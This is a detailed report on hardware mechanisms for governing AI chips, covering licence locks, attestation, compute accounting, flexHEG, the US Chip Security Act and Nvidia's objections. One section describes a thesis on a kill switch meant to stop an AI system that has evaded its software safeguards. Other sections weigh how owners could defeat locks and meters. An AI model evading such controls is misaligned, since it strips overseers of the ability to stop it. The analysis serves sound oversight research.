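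Vladimir_Nesov thought that self-destruction would achieve little. Someone who wants to train a large model needs thousands of working chips, and can sacrifice a few to learn what triggers it. The same reasoning counts in favour of a lock with thousands of blocks, because whatever the attacker learns from the first few chips, they still have to alter all the others.

Security blocks avoid much of Cale's criticism because they don't need to detect tampering. The chip runs only with permission, so nobody has to decide whether a hot box or a cut wire is an attack, and technicians can open the package whenever they like. Cale came to think that putting the check on the same chip as the GPU was worth exploring. He had heard that changing a chip's logic without breaking it might be hard even for a state.

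His worries about false alarms and bugs still apply. Petrie suggests that blocks could include detectors for glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the voltage or fires a laser at the chip to make it skip a check. A triggered detector would reset its block's allowance. A false alarm would then mean renewing the allowance instead of losing the GPU, which is a great improvement, but the redundancy that makes the chip harder to attack also gives honest users more parts that can fail. If each detector gave a false alarm once in a hundred years, a data centre with 10,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would have about 270 false alarms a day, and any of them could interrupt a training run.

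A bug in a fixed circuit is also permanent. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects designers to control the risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits they buy. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, which engineers find when they test the chip, but a security flaw may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

Cale instead proposed keeping the GPUs in a guarded data centre, like a military base or a site that several parties monitor together. Guards and cameras would only have to detect a theft, which is much easier than preventing one. Cale assumed that a thief would need months to put stolen GPUs to use, leaving time to respond. Technicians could maintain the equipment normally, and the anti-tampering parts would be a second line of defence. The plan would work only if the cameras were reliable and the parties had agreed to respond seriously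 to a breach. It also would not help with a chip that a smuggler has already taken to an unknown place, which is the case a licence lock is supposed to handle.

### A kill switch on a monitor's signal

Forzani's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), takes a related idea closer to a working circuit. Forzani designed a module that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted monitor outside the system sends a trigger, which makes it a kill switch rather than a licence lock. The module is meant to stop an AI system that has got round its software safeguards, so it has no software controls for that system to attack.

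The trigger is a 64-byte encrypted message that includes proof that the sender knows a secret key, which the module also stores. A counter lets the module reject old, recorded triggers. The module looks for the trigger in the data that the GPU writes to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the AI model can observe.

Forzani wrote the design in RTL (register-transfer level), the detailed circuit description from which engineers produce a chip's layout, and verified it on two GPU designs called TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones and switched as intended. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The module would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. A millionth of an H100's transistors is 80,000, about as many as two of Petrie's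 security blocks contain.

These results are good evidence that an authenticated off-switch can be small and fast, but they don't show that it can resist the chip's owner. An owner can keep the GPU running by cutting off the monitor, or use an ion beam to disable one module instead of thousands. Anyone who extracts the stored key can also create valid triggers. If many GPUs had the same key, a thief could use it to switch off other people's GPUs.

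### From a design to a working chip

Petrie bases his size estimates on circuits that other researchers had already built or designed, and he has not shown a complete block working inside an AI chip. The blocks take up little room, but placing thousands of them among the fastest circuits on a chip complicates the layout. Signals there have to arrive within a fraction of a nanosecond, so designers would need to find places where a short delay does no harm. This would require substantial work by a leading chip designer. Outsiders would then have to be convinced that the finished chips match the published design. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a random sample, which would also help expose a back door added at the factory.

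A lock built into new silicon also can't be added to chips already made. In 2024 Petrie allowed two to four years for secure hardware, and CNAS's estimate for its security module was similar. Until then, people would keep buying chips without the lock. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the total computing power of chips without locks would be about 5 times today's after two years and 28 times after four.

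If every new chip had the lock from then on, the older chips' share of computing power would halve every ten months and fall below a tenth after about 33 months. The whole process would take roughly five to seven years from when a chipmaker started work, and longer if sales slowed or some manufacturers left the lock out. By then, some of the old chips would have broken down or become too expensive to run, but the rest could still train models without anyone's permission unless their owners had installed a lock in firmware.

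## Can permission to train depend on what a chip reports?

The locks described so far count how much work a chip does but don't identify the work. An issuer who wants to limit only the training of very large models needs to know more. Attestation could help, because a chip can sign a report about itself and the issuer can refuse to renew its operating licence if the report shows that a rule was broken. Nvidia's data-centre chips already produce signed reports that identify the chip and its software. The issuer would also need a trustworthy count of the chip's work and a record of which other chips it worked with, and the reports provide neither.

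### Who makes the report and who checks it

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It divides attestation among three roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to let the device onto a network. In a roadworthiness test, the car supplies the evidence, a garage checks it, and an insurer relies on the certificate.

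The verifier and the relying party apply separate rules. A verifier might find that a chip's firmware is genuine but two versions old, and the relying party would decide whether that is good enough. A regulator could play both roles, or it could let the chipmaker check the evidence and decide only whether to grant operating licences. In the document's "passport model", the device collects the result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. This would suit a data centre that exchanges messages with the issuer on a physical drive.

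RFC 9334 is an informational document, not an internet standard. It defines the roles in attestation and the messages between them, but it doesn't include a test that a chip could pass, so a law that only cited it would leave most of the design open. A law that required a detailed attestation standard would settle more of the design, and would also make standards bodies' patent rules relevant.

One of the document's examples is close to a licence lock. Some malicious software prevents a device from restarting, which blocks the updates that would remove the software. As a defence, a timer in a protected part of the device forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results showing that the device is healthy. A timer that halted the device instead of restarting it would be a licence lock that depends on a report.

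### What Nvidia's service checks

Nvidia runs a verifier for its own GPUs. A hospital that rents a GPU from a cloud company might use the verifier to confirm that the chip is genuine and in a secure mode before sending patient records. The GPU is the attester and the hospital is the relying party.

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, describe how the service checks a GPU's report. After receiving the report, the service fetches reference measurements, which show what the report should contain if the software is genuine. A "measurement" here is a fingerprint calculated from a piece of software, not a reading of how hard the chip is working. The service then confirms that the signatures are valid, compares the report with the reference, and returns a signed token with the result.

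Intel's attestation service passes GPU reports on to Nvidia's. Intel (2026) publishes a sample token for a pair of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The token gives each chip's model, unique identity number, and driver and firmware versions. It also records whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and whether the nonce and signatures are correct. No field gives the number of operations the chip has performed or the hours it has run, so the token gives no sign of whether the chip is training a model.

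Running a gate on such a service would create practical problems. A single request to Intel's service covers at most eight GPUs, so a data centre with 10,000 would need 1,250 requests for each round of renewals. Intel warns that if Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable, the customer gets no token, and the nonce may expire before the request goes through. Customers can run the verifier on their own premises, but it still needs reference values and certificate checks from Nvidia. When Nvidia provides the service, it also collects the GPU's unique identity and the customer's IP address, which usually gives a rough location. A regulator looking for smuggled chips would welcome that information, but a foreign government might object to an American company having it.

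### From a report to a gate

Relying parties already use these reports to control access to data. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a system on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The relying party checks the main processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs together before releasing secrets such as decryption keys. Nvidia documents a similar arrangement, in which a broker releases secrets according to rules that the customer sets.

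A GPU that fails one of these checks can't read the protected data, but it can still run anything else, so a developer who trains a model on their own data doesn't need a key from anyone. To control training, the issuer has to withhold something the chip itself needs to run, such as an operating licence.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests combining a licence lock with software that reports how a chip is used. Firmware would require the chip to obtain authorisation from time to time, and the issuer would grant it only after auditors had received evidence that the chip's use complied with the rules. A developer could still stop reporting by switching to other software, but would then lose the use of the chip when its licence ran out.

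At each renewal, the chip would send a signed report of its identity, its firmware version and its use since the last renewal. The verifier would check that the report was genuine, and the issuer would sign a new licence if the report met its rule. The chip would then verify the licence as described in earlier sections.

Each report would have to cover the whole period since the last one, whereas today's tokens describe a chip only at the moment of the request. Otherwise, an owner could run approved software when a report was due and something else between reports. The chip would therefore need a running record that its owner can't reset, so that each report starts where the previous one ended. The issuer would also have to treat a missing report as a failure, because owners with something to hide would otherwise not send one.

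### A prototype that rations queries

A small working gate has existed since 2023, though it controls the use of a finished model, not the training of a new one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, built it with the start-up Mithril Security. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents it as a way for the owner of a valuable model to lease it to somebody they don't fully trust.

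Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes an arrangement in which the borrower runs the model on their own premises, inside an enclave. This is a protected area of a processor that is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. The enclave starts without a model. It contacts the owner's server and proves by attestation that it is running the agreed code, and the owner then sends the encrypted model. Each user has an allowance of queries, which the enclave checks before it answers. When the allowance runs out, the owner can grant more or refuse. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

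The owner switches the model off by shutting down their own server. The enclave can then no longer get approval, so it refuses all further queries. This is a licence lock with almost no reserve, which means a network fault would also stop the model.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the prototype was not necessarily ready for real use. It ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. The prototype's allowance is also a poor measure of computing, because a long query to a large language model can take far more computing than a short one. The gate locks only the model, so a borrower who loses access still has a working server and could train something else on it.

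*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a second project by the same partners, on training. It presents a proof of concept for a record, based on hardware security features, that lets other people check where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. An issuer could ask for such a record before renewing an operating licence. Without a lock, though, a developer who didn't want to produce one could train the model anyway.

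### A licence for 10²¹ operations

Suppose each operating licence allows 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible average for an H100 during training. The chip would use up the licence in 10²¹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At half the speed, the licence would last 58 days.

Ten thousand such licences allow 10²⁵ operations in total. Ansari explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more operations than this faces extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. But the licences limit only the total amount of computing, not the size of any one model, as these four ways of using them show.

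| Use of 10,000 licences | Time taken | Largest single training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips train one model | 29 days | 10²⁵ operations |
| 1,000 chips train one model, using ten licences each | 289 days | 10²⁵ operations |
| 100 groups of 100 chips train one model each | 29 days | 10²³ operations |
| 10,000 chips do unrelated jobs | 29 days | 10²¹ operations |

An issuer that knew only how many licences it had granted could not tell these cases apart. It could refuse to give any one owner 10,000 or more, but that would block a cloud company with 100,000 chips, which would need ten times that many licences every month even if all its customers were running small jobs. The rule would also miss a single large run if the developer divided its chips among several companies that each stayed under the limit.

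Reports can also arrive too late to stop a training run. If 10,000 chips receive their licences on the same day and report only at renewal, the first reports arrive after 29 days, when the run of 10²⁵ operations is complete. The issuer can refuse to renew, but the model already exists. To get a report a tenth of the way through the run, the issuer would have to cut each licence to 10²⁰ operations, which last less than three days. With licences of that size, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete the whole run by the time they first reported. Larger clusters therefore need smaller licences or more frequent reports between renewals.

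### One large run or many small jobs

To tell one large run from many small ones, the issuer needs to know which chips worked together and whether a job continued an earlier one. Chips training the same model exchange data constantly, so the issuer can start with a map of the network. Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol in which the hardware attached to each chip requests permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of other chips. If the authority approves, it supplies the encryption keys the chips need. An issuer running this protocol would know, for example, that 10,000 chips could communicate only in groups of 100.

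Even separate groups can add up to one large run over time if a developer saves a half-trained model and loads it again as a supposedly new job. A developer could also claim that 20% of a data centre was training models and the rest was serving users, when all of it was working on a single run.

Software that recognises training from its side effects would not be enough to decide who may train. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, the software would misclassify about 500 of 10,000 jobs, and nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. It would also label a hundred small runs and one large run alike as training.

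Petrie and Aarne's more direct solution attaches a history to the data. Every chip keeps a list of the chips whose work could have influenced its current results, with a count of operations for each. When it sends data to another chip, it sends the list too. The receiving chip adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears on both. The sum of the counts is the amount of computing behind the result.

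Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the messages carried only a running total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With a list, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the list would be about 280 kB for 10,000 chips and about 30 MB for a million. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

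Data from outside the system has no such history, so an owner could use it to bring in a half-trained model. One remedy is for an auditor to inspect incoming data and vouch for its fingerprint. Another is to delay the use of large amounts of new data. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to wait three months, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, with nine waits between them totalling 27 months. Petrie and Aarne say 30 months because they count ten restarts. The wait would also delay honest developers who wanted to train on recent data, unless an auditor could clear the data sooner.

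Developers may also need to prove they have not carried out a forbidden run. Petrie and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which signed receipts for every job and for idle time add up to the full capacity of the data centre. The receipts would have to be nearly complete, because a run of 10²⁴ operations could be hidden if a tenth of the 10²⁵ in the example were unaccounted for. The system could still protect trade secrets by combining the receipts into a single statement, for instance that no model took more than 10²⁵ operations.

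No accounting of a chip's work can establish how somebody will use the output. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip cannot detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

### The missing meter

All these schemes need an accurate count of the work each chip has done. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their use. Even the H100 has no sealed log. Somebody with full control of the server can reset the chip's counters, or forge or suppress their readings. If an owner could make each chip count only half its operations, each licence in the example would allow 2 × 10²¹ operations, and 10,000 licences would cover a run twice as large as the issuer intended.

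Attestation would not correct the count. A valid signature shows that the report came from a particular chip and hasn't been changed since, but the chip can sign a false reading. Attestation can also show that the metering firmware is genuine, which helps if the firmware protects the counters. But Monfared and colleagues point out that Nvidia's secure mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. Smugglers and hostile states would have the physical access that such attacks require.

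In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development. He also found that compute rules and voluntary schemes in the European Union, the United States and Britain had relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Regulators could now use cloud companies' billing records as a partial substitute, since these show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But the records don't cover companies that own their data centres, and one cloud company's records don't show what a customer used on other clouds.

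Monfared and colleagues explored whether an outsider could infer a GPU's activity without trusting its counters. The outsider sends the GPU a puzzle containing a nonce (a number used only once) and times the answer. If the GPU takes longer than it should, it may be busy with something else. Some puzzles occupy the circuits that multiply matrices, which perform most of the computation in AI, and others test whether data is in the GPU's own memory. The outsider can also adjust the difficulty to set how much of the GPU's capacity the puzzles require.

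The paper describes its results as rough indicators and does not claim that the method withstands every attack. Some of the puzzles use considerable power, and all of them take time from paying work. An owner who saw a puzzle arrive could pause a hidden job until the GPU had solved it, so the outsider would have to send puzzles often and unpredictably. Even then, a slow answer would show only that the GPU was busy, not how many operations it had contributed to which model.

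### Putting the rule beside the chip

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) is a proposal to add a separate "guarantee processor" that measures an AI chip's work and can enforce rules about it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set it out in an August 2024 interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, building on an idea of their co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside the same sealed enclosure. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, keep the lists of operations described above, and block work that breaks a rule.

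Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Data from other servers already passes through the controller, and companies other than the chipmaker can supply the controller. The guarantee processor would not have to rely on the AI chip's own report of what it computed, because it could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. For Nvidia's Blackwell, they would like it to match the speed of one of the chip's 192 processing cores, which would take roughly 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of that chip's computing power.

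The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from removing the processor or feeding it false data. One version has a fine conducting mesh in its walls and a sensor that detects any change in the mesh's electrical properties. If someone breaks in, the enclosure could wipe the chip's secrets and also destroy the chip, for example with a surge from a capacitor. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, which makes it harder to seal. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into the best enclosures available today, but don't know what it would cost per chip. An enclosure that only revealed tampering could be simpler.

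Governments that distrust each other would also have to trust the guarantee processor, so its design would be open and, as with Petrie's security blocks, auditors could check a random sample of chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that at least two of them produce, so that a back door in one could not change the outcome by itself.

An update to the rules could require signatures from several parties, as with shared control of operating licences. A small change to a threshold might need a simple majority, while replacing the rules entirely might need a larger one. An update could also change who approves later updates. To stop owners from ignoring a new rule, each operating licence could specify the oldest version of the rules it works with, so a chip that had not installed the update would stop when its current licence ran out.

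An owner might reasonably fear that the parties would use this power to shut down all of the owner's chips. Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent fallback that lets a chip run at reduced performance whatever the parties decide. The fallback would have to be fast enough to protect owners but slow enough that the rules still constrain them. No one could fix a security flaw in it without the owner's cooperation.

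FlexHEG could also make operating licences much less intrusive. A guarantee processor that tracked each run could allow all work below 10²⁵ operations and require a licence only when a run was about to exceed that limit. The owners of the 10,000 unrelated jobs in the example would never need a licence. They would have to accept a device that monitors everything their chips do, but it could do so without disclosing the details.

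So far, flexHEG is mostly a plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the modules "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler operating licences at the same time. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures power consumption in fine detail, but that is far less than a sealed processor would do to track a training run across thousands of chips. Ansari notes that published work has not addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

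In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished building the next generation of data centres. They thought an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, which could be deployed in two to four years if it was easy to fit to existing equipment. They estimated that if chipmakers had to build the system into their chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI development.

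## Will governments require such locks, and will chipmakers build them?

No government is known to require a licence lock on AI chips, and Nvidia, the leading maker, has publicly rejected kill switches. The closest thing to a mandate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that was close to becoming law in early December 2026. It would make exporters show that nobody had smuggled their chips, but a chip found in the wrong country would keep working. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans another bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to check for an operating licence.

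### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House in May 2025 with Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others. A House committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the effort gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

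The sponsors then tried to attach the Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Unnamed people told Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version. They also said the text had changed little. On 4 December the Act was still only a proposal, because Congress had yet to publish and pass the defence bill.

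Huizenga set out a full text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered for the House defence bill in June. The final wording may differ. In the June text, every covered chip that someone exports, or moves between or within foreign countries, needs a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The term covers more than electronics. It includes:

- periodic audits or stock counts at the approved site;
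- periodic written statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or from another body that the Commerce Department trusts;
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce would choose among these, and could set different rules for different regions and companies. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip. The text exempts chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware. The first round of rules could rely only on techniques that were already feasible when the Act became law, which would exclude nearly all the designs in earlier sections.

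If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. It could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

The committee's March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes it. The June text instead requires what is consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, which gives the department more room to ask for little. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects to "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia could have passed such an audit.

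The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee's version, Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff to write rules, handle export licence applications and prepare reports, costing $12 million through 2031. A licence lock would also need an issuer that could answer renewal requests every day for as long as the chips were in use.

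### Would the Act rule out a kill switch?

Under the June text, the Act cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop or limit a chip outside a permitted area. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The fund, which supports the Act, is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

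That claim is too strong. The clause means that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, not that it forbids Commerce to do so. The Act also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers in place, and CNAS's 2024 proposal to tie operating licences to the terms of an export licence would rely on such powers. The Congressional Budget Office explains that it does not count new conditions on an export licence as a federal mandate, because exporters cannot presume that Commerce will approve the licence.

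The Act's second stage might also allow Commerce to require licence locks. Within two years, Commerce would have to assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and it could then require the ones it considered appropriate. If it completed the first assessment at the end of 2028, it would have until the end of 2030 to impose them. A licence lock is a way to prevent unauthorised use. Commerce could argue that the clause on kill switches limits only what the Act directs it to do, and that this later power is optional. A chipmaker would reply that Congress mentioned kill switches to exclude them. The chipmaker's reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but the wording does not settle the matter.

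The same assessment would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. For licence locks, there is still little public evidence on this, and much of it is informal, like the estimate of ion-beam prices that Cale received on LessWrong.

### Foster's operating-licence bill

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed several chips, has wanted a lock since before the Chip Security Act existed. He told Reuters then that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing a chip from booting up if it wasn't properly licensed under export controls. The Act he later co-sponsored covers only tracking.

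He now intends to introduce the other part in the new year. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, describes a requirement for licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. The Argentine news site Infobae gives the same account and contrasts this requirement with the Act, which would reveal where a chip is but would not let anyone disable it.

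Foster has not published the bill's text, and the short description leaves most of the design open. If a chip checked for permission only when it joined a network, an owner who kept it connected would need to pass the check only once, and an owner who kept it on an isolated network might never have to. A licence that expired after a set time, as in Petrie's firmware design, would deal with both cases. The bill would also have to name an issuer and decide whether chips in American data centres need operating licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If each of those chips needed a weekly operating licence, the issuer would have to sign about 46 million a year. A server could easily sign that many, but someone would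 have to decide which owners should get them.

Foster's party won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, which should make it easier for him to get a hearing. A law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the pending chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. A bill requiring a way to disable chips would probably meet more resistance than one requiring a way to locate them.

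### What chipmakers say they can build

The public dispute over feasibility has been about location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Trade associations also argued that the technology needed validation "at a global deployment scale" and that many data centres have no outside connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it, and that disconnected sites could use audits instead.

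Foster described Nvidia's view differently to MIT Technology Review. He said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster has a stake in the issue and the remark is second-hand, so it would not prove much on its own.

Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require this software from customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing, so that the US government could audit where the chips were. The announcement came during a political scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation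 for suspected chip smuggling. The requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that location reporting is infeasible. Nvidia has not said publicly whether the software would withstand an owner determined to fake a location.

The companies also dispute the need for tracking. Infobae reports that in October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of controlled American products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. Both claims could be true, since Nvidia was comparing the diversion with China's total capacity, but the estimate is large enough to explain why Congress kept returning to the subject.

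Foster's account is about the tracking measures in the Act, and Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but does not stop them, so none of this is an admission that Nvidia could build a licence lock.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia stated in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

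Nvidia's main argument is that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system, but an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could disable every chip that had it. Nvidia compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car. It lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the places where a failure would matter, and argues that customers would stop trusting American technology.

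Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip protected users' messages, but the government had access to keys that could unlock them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that location checks are nothing like the Clipper chip. The software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, but could not read its data, slow it down or turn it off. It could be installed as an update, while the Clipper chip needed special hardware. This is a good defence of the Chip Security Act, but it does not extend to licence locks, because the Action Fund says that it does not want kill switches either. Foster's next bill will therefore need other arguments.

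Medical scanners and radar are weak examples to use against a rule that covers only data-centre chips, although hospitals do rent such chips. A licence lock has no "off" command for an intruder to send, and the designs in earlier sections are public, so the owner would know about the lock when buying the chip. The Clipper chip gave the government a way to read private messages, whereas renewing a basic licence requires only the chip's identity.

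But a narrower version of Nvidia's argument still holds. An attack or failure at the issuer could stop many chips. Several regulators could share the signing key, but every owner would depend on their continued approval, and knowing about the lock would not let an owner switch it off. Nvidia's phrase "a permanent flaw beyond user control" fits Petrie's unchangeable silicon design quite well. A firmware lock is easier to repair than one in silicon, but also easier to remove.

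Nvidia's position is also less absolute than its slogan. The company accepts optional software that the user controls, and its own virtual-GPU software reduces performance when a customer has no valid software licence. It objects to controls that come with the chip and that the customer cannot refuse. A lock that smugglers could decline would not serve its purpose, so better engineering cannot resolve this disagreement.

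### Who would be watched?

Another objection is that chip controls would lead to mass surveillance. Scott Alexander answers it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The post defends Plan A, a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement to slow AI development, under which chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections.

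Alexander compares this with the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies keep records and pass inspections, and most other people hardly notice. An H100 costs about $40,000, so no phone or laptop contains one. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. He guesses that the rules would make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries, without affecting most people's freedom. His first estimate was 75%.

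He also points to existing rules, writing that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security and to have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. The rules were part of the administration's plan to sell certain chips to China and drew little public protest.

This is a persuasive answer to the fear that governments would inspect everyone's computer. It is less persuasive about Plan A's power to stop chips. Software in the data centres' chips would eventually let either the United States or China halt their work at any time, and cruder kill switches would be used until the software was ready. Medicine regulators have no comparable power over pills a pharmacy has already bought. Alexander concedes that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. A data centre would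 have the same kind of problem if its operating licence failed to arrive, and if two rival governments could each halt it, a quarrel between them might be enough to shut it down.

Under the Chip Security Act, the government would collect less information than under Plan A, but more than the Act's supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a system in which companies keep the location data and notify the government only if they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Huizenga's June text would let the Commerce Department itself verify the location of any exported chip and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. That is closer to a national register of exported AI chips, although it would not show what the chips were being used to compute.

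### China and other buyers

China's reaction gives some support to Nvidia's argument about trust. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act was then only a bill in committee, so a proposal was enough to give the regulator grounds for suspicion. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to publicise the allegation whether or not it believed it. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has since repeatedly denounced the Act and its companion bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

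Other countries might object to a lock even if they trusted its engineering. Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement political, because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would gain power over everyone else's computing. Supporters often compare such schemes to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent but cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

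Governments could make chips with security mechanisms easier to export. The June text asks Commerce to recommend whether to do so for particular countries. A buyer that now struggles to get American chips might accept a location check in return. An operating licence is a bigger concession, because the buyer would pay in full for chips whose licence a foreign government could later let lapse.

### How ready each mechanism is

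Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that require research and development are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The table lists some of these ratings alongside the position in US law on 4 December 2026.

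| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on sales | Currently deployable | In force |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | An option in the Chip Security Act |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | An option in the Chip Security Act |
| Register of chips | Near-term | The Act would let Commerce keep one |
| Licence lock using security features already on sale | Near-term | Foster has announced a bill but published no text |
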